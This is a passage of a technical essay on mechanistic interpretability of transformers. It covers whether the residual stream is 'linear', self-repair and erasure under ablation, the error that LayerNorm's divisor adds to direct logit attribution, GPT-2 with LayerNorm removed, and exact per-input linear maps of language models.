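In all six runs, the final value is exactly the sum of $h$ and the layer's output. However, adding the same $v$ to $h$ changes the final value by 0, 1 or 2 depending on the starting value of $h$, so the change cannot be computed from $v$ alone. Linearity would require the change to be the same for every starting value, which the exact sum within each run does not guarantee.

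### Networks without residual connections

Hewitt also argues that the sum does not depend on residual connections. In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer's output replaces the previous vector, but we can still write the current vector as a sum over all layers, with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on the rest. If such a sum made transformers deeply linear, every other neural network would be deeply linear too.

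The two sums are not equally useful, although the point about the word "linear" is fair. Suppose the embedding is 1 and two layers output 2 and 3. Without residual connections, the final value is 3, and the last layer's output is the only term in the sum. The first layer may have had a large influence on that 3, but the sum doesn't show it. With residual connections, the final value is 6, and the sum has separate terms for the embedding (1), the first layer (2) and the second layer (3).

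Residual connections also change the effect of an intervention. Without them, the term $v$ disappears from the equation above, and the final change depends entirely on how the later layers respond. With them, $v$ reaches the end as a separate term, and the later responses either add to it or cancel it, but the architecture doesn't determine which. Elhage and colleagues include this qualification when they write that information persists in the stream "unless another layer actively deletes it".

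### What layers read and write

Hewitt also rejects the weaker claim that layers at least "read" from the stream and "write" to it linearly. He says that beginning with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function any more linear. The first matrix of an MLP also doesn't usually limit which directions in the stream the MLP can respond to, because the MLP has more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

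In GPT-2 small, each attention head's value matrix maps the 768 dimensions of the normalized stream to 64, so the normalized stream can change in 704 dimensions without affecting that head's value vectors. This need not be true of a whole layer, because its 12 heads have 768 value dimensions in total.

Hewitt gives the formula $\text{Norm}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$ for what an MLP adds to the stream, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and concludes that the output isn't linear even in the activations of the MLP's neurons. This is true of some models but not others. A standard pre-norm model normalizes before $W_1$, so doubling every neuron's activation doubles the vector that the neurons add to the stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the formulas for four models, and Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral all have this form. Gemma 2 also normalizes the MLP's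 output, so doubling every activation leaves the added vector unchanged.

Hewitt's objection therefore applies to Gemma 2 but not to the other three models. In those three, what the neurons write to the stream is linear in their activations, although the activations are still nonlinear functions of the stream.

### What additive methods can rely on

Adding vectors to the stream can still change a model's high-level behaviour, which Hewitt calls a fascinating empirical result. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for a model to learn functions for which this works. He objects to people citing the architecture as a reason to trust additive methods.

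The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer, to see which token scores highest there. The last layer is not a linear function of the middle one, so linearity does not justify treating the result as the model's provisional prediction. Hewitt thinks such methods must be justified by their results, for example by showing that steering works better than prompting or further training. He does grant that the logits are a linear function of the last layer's vector, a fact that has helped people work out the width of proprietary models.

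Most of the evidence on how much later layers change their outputs in practice comes from ablation, in which researchers remove or replace a component's output during a run.

### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of a component is the change in the model's output when we subtract the component's vector from the final stream without rerunning any layers. The total effect is the change when we alter the component and rerun all later layers. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a component adds 2 to a stream whose value is 1. The later layer receives 3 and adds −3, so the final value is 0. Subtracting 2 from the final value gives −2, so the direct effect is 2. If we instead remove the component and rerun the later layer, that layer receives 1 and adds −1. The final value is still 0, so the total effect is 0.

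Researchers usually measure a component's direct effect on a logit by computing the component's share of that logit with the final normalization divisor held fixed. They call this direct logit attribution (DLA).

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses toy models to illustrate two different ways a component can have a direct effect but no total effect. Suppose a component outputs 2. Under erasure, a later component outputs the negative of its input, so the sum is 0 whether or not we ablate the first component. Under self-repair, a backup outputs nothing while the first component works and outputs 2 when it doesn't, so the sum is 2 in both cases. In the second case, the first component does contribute to the output, but the backup can replace it.

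### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues looked for these patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, reran the rest of the model and recorded the logit of the token the model originally ranked first.

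For most layers and prompts, removing a layer had a larger direct effect than total effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer might also break later layers that depend on it, which would make the total effect at least as large as the direct one. When an attention layer that supported the answer was removed, a later attention layer often increased its own support. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading token also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they made up for about 70 percent of the lost logit. The responses were also fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 percent of the variance.

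One earlier explanation was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups for them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the expected drop in the correct token's logit minus the actual drop. If removing a head should lower the logit by 0.5 but lowers it by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and irregular. The amount for a single head varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the correct logit rose after they removed a head that had supported it.

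Part of the compensation came from normalization. In some Pythia models, attention and MLP layers run side by side, so nothing follows the last layer's heads except the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda saw self-repair there too. If $S$ is the divisor in the original run, $S'$ the divisor after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ the change in the head's direct contribution, measured with the old divisor, then

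$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE .$$

Suppose the logit is 10, an attention head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the stream, so that the normalization divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ with $S/S' = 1.02$. The smaller divisor scales the remaining 9.5 up to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with that head's output from unrelated text. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they replaced the output with zeros instead, the divisor shrank on all of those tokens.

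Normalization restored around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, and they advise treating it only as an indication. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair, which equals the share of direct effect only if self-repair is complete.

They traced much of the rest to individual neurons that had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less when the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined.

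### Erasure of earlier outputs

To see erasure in an ordinary run, we need to know how much of an early output is still in the stream later on. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measure this with the projection ratio

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is the stream at a later point. If $b = (2, 0)$ and the stream is (2, 5), the ratio is 1. If a later component then adds (−1.8, 0), it drops to 0.1.

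In GELU-4L, a four-layer model, the output of one first-layer head stayed in the stream almost unchanged until the end of the second layer. Over 300 samples of the model's training data, the ratio of remaining to original output was close to 1 up to that point, but its median fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of it.

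To test whether the early head's output caused the opposing vectors, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input to the six heads' value vectors and left it in the stream everywhere else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to the early head's output.

A DLA score for the early head doesn't include this erasure. Janiak and colleagues compared how much the head and the vectors that erased its output each contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. On average, the erasing vectors cancelled about 61 percent of the head's apparent contribution.

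They also constructed four prompts on which the score was large but misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". According to DLA, the early head raised "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed, whereas the scores of the other heads they tested changed a lot under the same replacement. The head's share is a real term in the sum, but it is roughly the same for any text, so it isn't evidence that the head processed the prompt's content.

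Janiak and colleagues recommend varying the prompts and combining DLA with interventions. Similarly, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their share of a logit difference and tests selected heads by ablating and replacing them. It does not assume that the shares add up to the effect of an intervention.

### Newer and larger models

Something like the erasure in GELU-4L, a tiny model, also occurs in larger ones. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found it in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not GPT-2 or Phi. They recorded each layer's output on about 100,000 tokens without intervening and calculated the cosine similarity between layers, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between neighbouring layers averaged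 about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model, while more distant layers showed no such opposition on average. If two vectors have equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

The cancellation was selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along the directions most prominent in the preceding layer's output. The layer responded to one unit of change with about −1 in some directions, cancelling the change, and with about +0.5 in others, reinforcing it.

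Model size also affects how far direct and total effects diverge. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". In six Pythia models, they ablated heads that retrieve the correct name. They chose the ablations so that the direct effect would reduce the lead of "Mary" over "John" by about 0.8 logits in every model, then measured the actual reduction on 2,000 new prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

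| Pythia model | Direct loss (logits) | Actual loss (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, the correct name's lead grew slightly. This is partly because small models contain heads that strongly suppress the name the model is about to predict, and without the retrieval heads they have less to suppress. The suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model.

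The larger models still respond to the damage. In the 12B model, the net response of the other attention heads, excluding those that suppress the name, was only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive of these heads at their original outputs, the loss grew from 0.581 to 0.878. A small net response can therefore include important adjustments. The prompts all come from templates for one task, so the percentages may not hold for other tasks.

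Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler account of why later components respond at all. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values between their activation on the original statement (a dose $\lambda$ of 1) and their activation on its partner (a dose of −1), and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. The contributions roughly followed

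$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope counteracts the main neurons' signal in the normal run too, so when the signal weakens, the counteraction weakens in proportion. On this account, most self-repair comes from this weaker counteraction, and no backup has to switch on. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. This need not contradict the larger figure from Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a head shortens the stream vector, and replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar statement need not do so.

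Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, but the evidence is narrower. It comes mostly from one task and from units selected because their output vectors favour or suppress words about truth and falsity.

It does show that a model can respond almost linearly to some changes, even though nothing in the architecture guarantees it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Past a dose of −1, where the neurons take values more extreme than on either statement, the responses levelled off. Patrawala and colleagues saw a similar limit when they scaled a layer's output. The next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly as the output went from zero to twice its normal size, but began to weaken beyond that. Steering sometimes amplifies a direction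 to ten times its highest normal value, where a line fitted to ordinary activations is of little use.

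## Normalization and the error in component attributions

The components' vectors add exactly, but the LayerNorm before the unembedding is not linear, so dividing a logit among the components takes some care. Only the divisor in LayerNorm causes difficulty.

### What folds into the weights

LayerNorm's first step, subtracting the mean of the entries of $x$, is a linear map. It is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and it turns (1, 7) into (−3, 3). Multiplying by the gain $\gamma$ is linear too, and adding the bias $\beta$ only contributes a constant. The next operation in the model is a multiplication by some matrix $W$, often with a bias $b$, and we can move all three steps into it, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$:

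$$W\,\text{LayerNorm}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,P\big)\,x + \big(W\beta + b\big).$$

Suppose LayerNorm with gain $\gamma = (2, 1)$ and shift $\beta = (0, 1)$ is applied to $x = (1, 7)$, followed by a readout with weights (3, −1). LayerNorm centres $x$ to (−3, 3), divides by the standard deviation, 3, scales the result to (−2, 1) and shifts it to (−2, 2), so the readout is −8. The folded version multiplies the weights by the gain to get (6, −1), then centres them to get (3.5, −3.5). These weights give −21 on the original $x$. Dividing by 3 and adding the constant from the shift, 3 · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, gives −8 again.

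Folding does not change the model's outputs, and the interpretability library TransformerLens has a function for it. If a component adds the same number to every coordinate of a pre-norm stream, the addition has no effect on the output, because centring in every later norm subtracts it. In RMSNorm, only the gain needs folding.

LayerNorm's divisor cannot be folded into the weights because it changes with the input. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with batch normalization, which becomes an ordinary linear transformation after training. Ferrando and colleagues write LayerNorm as a single matrix, but the matrix contains $1/\sigma(x)$, so it is valid only for the input on which they measured $\sigma(x)$. Treating the measured value as a constant is called freezing the scale.

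### Splitting a normalized sum

Suppose the input to LayerNorm is a sum of vectors, $y = \sum_j y_j$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, $m(y) = \sum_j m(y_j)$, so centring the total is the same as centring each part. Substituting this into the definition gives a rule that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, call the distributive law of LayerNorm:

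$$\text{LayerNorm}(y) = \sum_j \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{\sigma(y)} + \beta .$$

We centre each part by its own mean but divide it by the standard deviation of the whole vector. For example, (1, 7) is the sum of (2, 0) and (−1, 7). Centring these parts gives (1, −1) and (−4, 4), and dividing both by 3, the standard deviation of (1, 7), gives (0.33, −0.33) and (−1.33, 1.33). These add up to (−1, 1), which is the correct normalized vector when $\gamma$ is all ones and $\beta$ is zero. Dividing each centred part by its own standard deviation would instead give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add up to zero.

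The rule involves no approximation. Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to two post-norm models, BERT and RoBERTa, to measure how much an attention layer mixes in from other tokens. They split the normalized output into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, then divided the length of the first by the sum of the two lengths. In BERT-base the ratio averaged 18.8 percent. An estimate from the attention weights alone would be 97.1 percent, because it leaves out the lengths of the vectors and the copy of the token that the residual connection preserves.

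With the residual connection included, the ratio was 22.3 percent without normalization and 18.8 percent with it. The divisor can't be responsible for the drop, because it is the same for all parts of a vector and cancels in any ratio between them. The drop must come from centring and the gain, and Kobayashi and colleagues attribute it to the gain.

### A component's share of a logit

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is the distributive law applied to the final normalization. Let $x$ be the final stream vector, $c$ the vector of one component and $w_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. The component's share of the token's logit is

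$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = w_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{c - m(c)}{\sigma(x)}\right).$$

The shares of all the components, plus the constant $w_t \cdot \beta$, add up exactly to the model's logit, apart from rounding error.

Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, adding 5 to all of them changes no probabilities. A component's contribution to a single logit can therefore be large without affecting the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version of the attribution that compares two tokens by replacing $w_t$ with the difference between their rows. A positive value means that the component raises the first token's logit relative to the second's.

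A component's direct effect is the amount by which the logit would fall if the component were absent. It differs from the component's share, and calculating it requires a new divisor. For example, if RMSNorm has no gain and the stream is the sum of $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, the stream is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and the normalized vector is (0.85, 1.13). Without $b$, the stream is (3, 0), the root mean square falls to 2.12, and the normalized vector is (1.41, 0). The table compares the shares with the direct effects, which are calculated as the value with the component minus the value without it.

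| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized sum | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Share of $a$ | 0.85 | 0 |
| Share of $b$ | 0 | 1.13 |
| Direct effect of $a$ | 0.85 | −0.28 |
| Direct effect of $b$ | −0.57 | 1.13 |

In a readout of the first coordinate, $b$ has a share of zero because its first coordinate is zero. But adding $b$ lowers the readout by 0.57, because it lengthens the stream and normalization then shrinks everything else more. The shares add up to the normalized vector, while the direct effects add up to (0.28, 0.85), a vector the model never computed.

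### How the error depends on the component

Write $\ell$ for the logit without its constant $w_t \cdot \beta$, $D$ for the component's share and $\sigma'$ for the divisor after removal. Rearranging the identity that Rushing and Nanda used in their study of self-repair gives the direct effect:

$$\text{DE} = D - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)(\ell - D).$$

The second term is the error in using DLA to predict the effect of removing a component. It depends on how much the divisor changes and on how large the rest of the logit is.

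With RMSNorm, $\sigma'/\sigma$ is the length of the stream after the component is removed, divided by the stream's original length. Removing a component that is perpendicular to the rest of the stream lowers the divisor by 0.5 percent if the component is a tenth as long as the whole stream, and by 13 percent if it is half as long. Small components therefore cause small errors in absolute terms.

However small a component is, the error can still be large compared with its share. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and one component contributed (0.03, 0.04), which is one percent of the stream and points in the same direction. The component's share of the normalized vector is (0.0085, 0.0113). Its direct effect is zero, because removing it shortens the stream without changing its direction, and normalization undoes the shortening. Making the component ten times smaller would divide its share by ten,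 but the direct effect would still be zero. The relative error depends on how closely the component is aligned with the stream and how large its share is compared with the logit.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

To find out what the divisor does in a trained model, Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each LayerNorm with a function they call FakeLN,

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta,$$

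where $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number, an average of the standard deviation over many tokens at the moment of replacement. FakeLN is affine, so all of it folds into the next matrix.

Replacing every norm at once broke the model beyond repair. They therefore replaced the norms one at a time, training the model for a few steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, between replacements. In GPT-2 small they began with the 12 norms before the MLP layers, two training steps apart. They then moved to the attention layers, replacing the norm for queries and keys before the one for values. They replaced the norm before the unembedding last, at step 104 of 300. They also added a loss term that penalized differences in $\sigma$ between positions. An early version without this term worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

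As a control, they trained a second copy of each model for the same number of steps with its norms left in place. The table gives the average loss on text from the Pile, a large mixed dataset, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The last two columns are differences between the others.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm | Increase over original | Increase over control |
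|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The largest increase in the table, 0.096, corresponds to a typical drop of about 9 percent in the probability of the correct token. An increase of 0.025 corresponds to a drop of 2.5 percent. For GPT-2 large, nearly all of the increase over the original also appears in the control, so fine-tuning caused most of it. Longer training did not close the gap to the controls, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit.

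The number of training steps needed for removal also grew more slowly than model size. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed 800 steps rather than 300. Each step used about half a million tokens. However, the procedure needed considerable tuning for the larger models, and training sometimes failed because the gradients exploded.

Normalization fixes the length of the final vector, which limits how large the logits can get. A fixed divisor removes this limit, so a stream vector that grows out of control produces equally extreme logits. For this reason, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the difference. They contained tabs, form feeds or line breaks in combinations absent from the fine-tuning data, after which the loss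 on single tokens reached the millions.

### The measured error of DLA

Baroni and colleagues then compared DLA with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile and measured both effects on the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

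The error was 49 percent in the original model (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 66) and 58 percent in the fine-tuned control (39 to 75). The intervals overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning increased the error. Without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero because $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are then the same number, which confirms that the divisor is the only source of disagreement between the two quantities.

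The typical error is half the effect, but part of it may be harmless because it concerns single logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 40 and 38, a head contributes 0.2 to the first and nothing to the second, and removing the head makes $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.01$. Let $\beta$ be zero. The logits become 39.8 · 1.01 = 40.20 and 38 · 1.01 = 38.38. The first logit rises by 0.20, whereas DLA predicted a fall of 0.20, so even the sign is wrong. But the first token's lead over the second falls from 2 to 1.82, close to the 1.80 that DLA predicted. The rescaling multiplies everything that remains after the head is removed, so the error is proportional to the remaining logit, or to the remaining difference when two logits are compared.

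The 49 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to studies that attribute logit differences, where the error could be much lower. The measurement also covers only attention heads in a single small model, and the error for any particular head could differ greatly from the average.

The models without LayerNorm are publicly available and their DLA scores equal direct effects, so researchers could use them in place of the originals. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution because the internals are similar but not identical. The scores are exact only for the altered models and may not match direct effects in the originals.

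### Attribution patching

Researchers have also blamed normalization for errors in a second method. In activation patching, researchers run a model on a "clean" prompt that it answers correctly and on a "corrupted" one that it usually gets wrong. They then copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how far the output recovers. Each activation they test requires a separate run.

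Attribution patching estimates all these results at once from a gradient. If $f$ is the output of the corrupted run as a function of an activation $a$, the estimate is

$$\nabla_a f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are. It treats the rest of the model as linear around the corrupted activation, so its estimate may be inaccurate when the clean activation is far away.

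Normalization can make this approximation fail badly. Let $f$ be the first coordinate of RMSNorm, and let the corrupted activation be (5, 0), for which $f$ is 1.41. A small change in the first coordinate has no effect on $f$ because normalization cancels it, and a small change in the second has no effect to first order. The gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated change in $f$ is zero for any clean activation. But if the clean activation is (0, 5), the true change is −1.41. Neel Nanda, who introduced the method, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

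Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to be more accurate in a model without LayerNorm. They used 480 prompts that require naming the right person ("Mary" or "John") and patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, where the method is known to work poorly. Removing LayerNorm made almost no difference. The total error over all token positions, averaged over layers, was 0.026 higher without it on a normalized scale, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. At least on this task, the remaining error probably comes from the softmax in attention and the nonlinear function in the MLP layers.

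This agrees with the algebra. DLA involves only the final normalization, so removing the divisor makes it exact. Attribution patching at an early layer approximates every nonlinear step between that layer and the output, of which the divisors are only some. Ferrando and colleagues describe integrated gradients, a remedy that applies to all of these steps. It averages the gradient along the straight line between two activations instead of measuring it at one end. In the example with (5, 0) and (0, 5), the exact average would recover the full change of −1.41, but approximating it takes several backward passes.

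### Components that act through the divisor

Some neurons appear to affect the output mainly by changing the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) described "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer. Their output vectors are long but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so the neurons add nearly the same small amount to every logit and would look unimportant under DLA.

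However, their vectors lengthen the stream, so the final normalization scales all the logits down. If a neuron doubles the divisor, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the tokens is unchanged, but the probabilities are more even. The vector $b$ in the earlier example scales down a readout of the first coordinate in the same way.

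Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. In the original model, this reduced the uncertainty of the predictions, measured by entropy, by over 3 percent, but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. Without LayerNorm, the neurons still had long output vectors, but replacing their activations changed neither the entropy nor the loss. This is strong evidence that the neurons work through the divisor. The pattern may not hold in every model, since Baroni and colleagues report that the effect on confidence was reversed in GPT-2 XL.

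The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the first gap as 0.0019, but it must be about 0.019 because its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. In GPT-2 XL, the gap rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three of these neurons in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. The researchers suggest that other layers, which had always received normalized inputs, also cope less well with inputs of varying norm.

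### Differences between positions

The divisor varies between tokens as well as between inputs, and the first token of a text is the extreme case. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's stream vector grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 at the third layer, nearly ten times the length at other positions. Such outliers are one form of massive activations. Normalization therefore shrinks a component's vector far more at the first position than it would shrink the same vector elsewhere.

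In the version without LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500. With a fixed divisor, nothing would have scaled a longer vector back down. The extra loss term encourages equal lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.

They also counted the attention heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention, a common pattern known as an attention sink. The share of such heads fell only from 55 to 45 percent. Most of this behaviour therefore does not depend on the unusual length of the first token's vector, although researchers had linked the two.

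### When a frozen scale is safe

The frozen scale is the correct one for splitting a logit the model computed into component shares. It is also safe for comparing the shares of different components at one position, because they all have the same divisor and the ratio between two shares does not depend on its value. The ratio of two heads' direct effects may differ from the ratio of their shares, because removing each head changes the divisor by a different amount.

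Comparisons between positions or prompts need more care because the divisor varies. If a head adds the same vector at two positions, but the divisor is 5 at one and 10 at the other, its share at the second is half as large. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the head's output was smaller there. Reporting the head's readout before division, alongside its share, helps distinguish a change in the head's output from a change in the rest of the stream.

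Each attention score depends on two positions. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) split the streams of a small transformer trained on the board game Othello into learned directions. They treat LayerNorm as linear and write each attention score as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each token. Every term contains the LayerNorm divisors of both positions, which are held fixed. Removing a direction at either position would change that position's divisor and rescale all the remaining terms.

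Holding the normalization divisor fixed predicts the effect of removing a component reasonably well when the removal hardly changes the divisor and the remaining logit, or logit difference, is not much larger than the component's share. The prediction is unreliable for components whose output has a large norm or is closely aligned with the residual stream, and for components that act mainly by changing the divisor, as confidence neurons do. Models such as Gemma 2 also normalize each layer's output, so calculating a head's share means holding two divisors fixed, and removing the head changes both.

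An analyst has little reason to rely on the approximation for a single component at the final layer, because the exact direct effect can be computed without rerunning any layers. The computation consists of subtracting one vector, normalizing again and multiplying by the unembedding matrix. If $\sigma'$ differs noticeably from $\sigma$, the analyst can report both the approximate and the exact values. For a group of components, the analyst has to remove them all together because their direct effects, unlike their shares, do not add up.

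## Linear maps exact for one input and linear maps fitted to many

Freezing the final divisor turns the last step of a transformer into a linear map that gives the correct logits on one input. Freezing every other nonlinear step in the same way gives a linear map from the input embeddings to the output, which is exact only on the input that produced it. Alternatively, researchers can replace one layer, or all the remaining layers, with a single matrix used on every input and accept some error. A small error can be uninformative in either case.

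### Freezing every nonlinear factor

In many current open models, each nonlinear step multiplies a linear function of the input by a factor that depends nonlinearly on the input. James Golden, an independent researcher, uses this structure to build an exact linear map in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025). Golden runs a model on a text, records these factors and then treats them as constants. In the table, $x^*$ is the recorded input to a step and $x$ is the variable input.

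| Step | What the model computes | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $\gamma \odot x / \text{RMS}(x)$ | $\gamma \odot x / \text{RMS}(x^*)$ |
| Gated neuron | $\text{Swish}(w \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x)$ | $\text{Swish}(w \cdot x^*)\,(v \cdot x)$ |
| Attention head | $\sum_j a_{ij}(x)\, W_O W_V x_j$ | $\sum_j a_{ij}(x^*)\, W_O W_V x_j$ |

A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, $w$ and $v$. Swish is the function $s \cdot \text{sigmoid}(s)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

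When $x$ equals $x^*$, both columns give the same result. The frozen steps only multiply by fixed matrices and add, so the whole model becomes linear in its input embeddings:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\, x_i^* .$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$, $J_i^{+}$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, and $y$ is the output vector that the unembedding matrix maps to logits. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and "detach" is the PyTorch command that excludes a quantity from differentiation. Attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another within a single prompt, also freeze attention weights and normalization scales.

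The output is again a sum, but over input tokens instead of components. The paths from input to output now also run through the MLP neurons, which was impossible in the path expansion of attention-only models. In the earlier example, a ReLU neuron receives 2 from one path and −3 from another, so it is off. With its gate frozen at 0, each path contributes 0, and their sum is the neuron's true activation, 0.

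The method requires linear layers without biases, as in many open models. In a model with biases, such as GPT-2, freezing the same factors would give an affine map, with the constant as a separate term.

### The size of the error

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B in size, and a few others such as OLMo 2 and Phi 4. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error was less than $10^{-13}$ of the output in length. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic, measured as a ratio of standard deviations. It also includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

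The error shrinks whenever the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it must be almost entirely rounding error. If the frozen map left out part of the computation, the error would eventually stop shrinking. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, does not come close to the model's output.

The matrices are large, and each text needs its own set. For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Computing the matrices for eight tokens takes around ten seconds on one GPU. For longer texts, Golden computes only the strongest directions of each matrix, such as the top 16 for texts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B.

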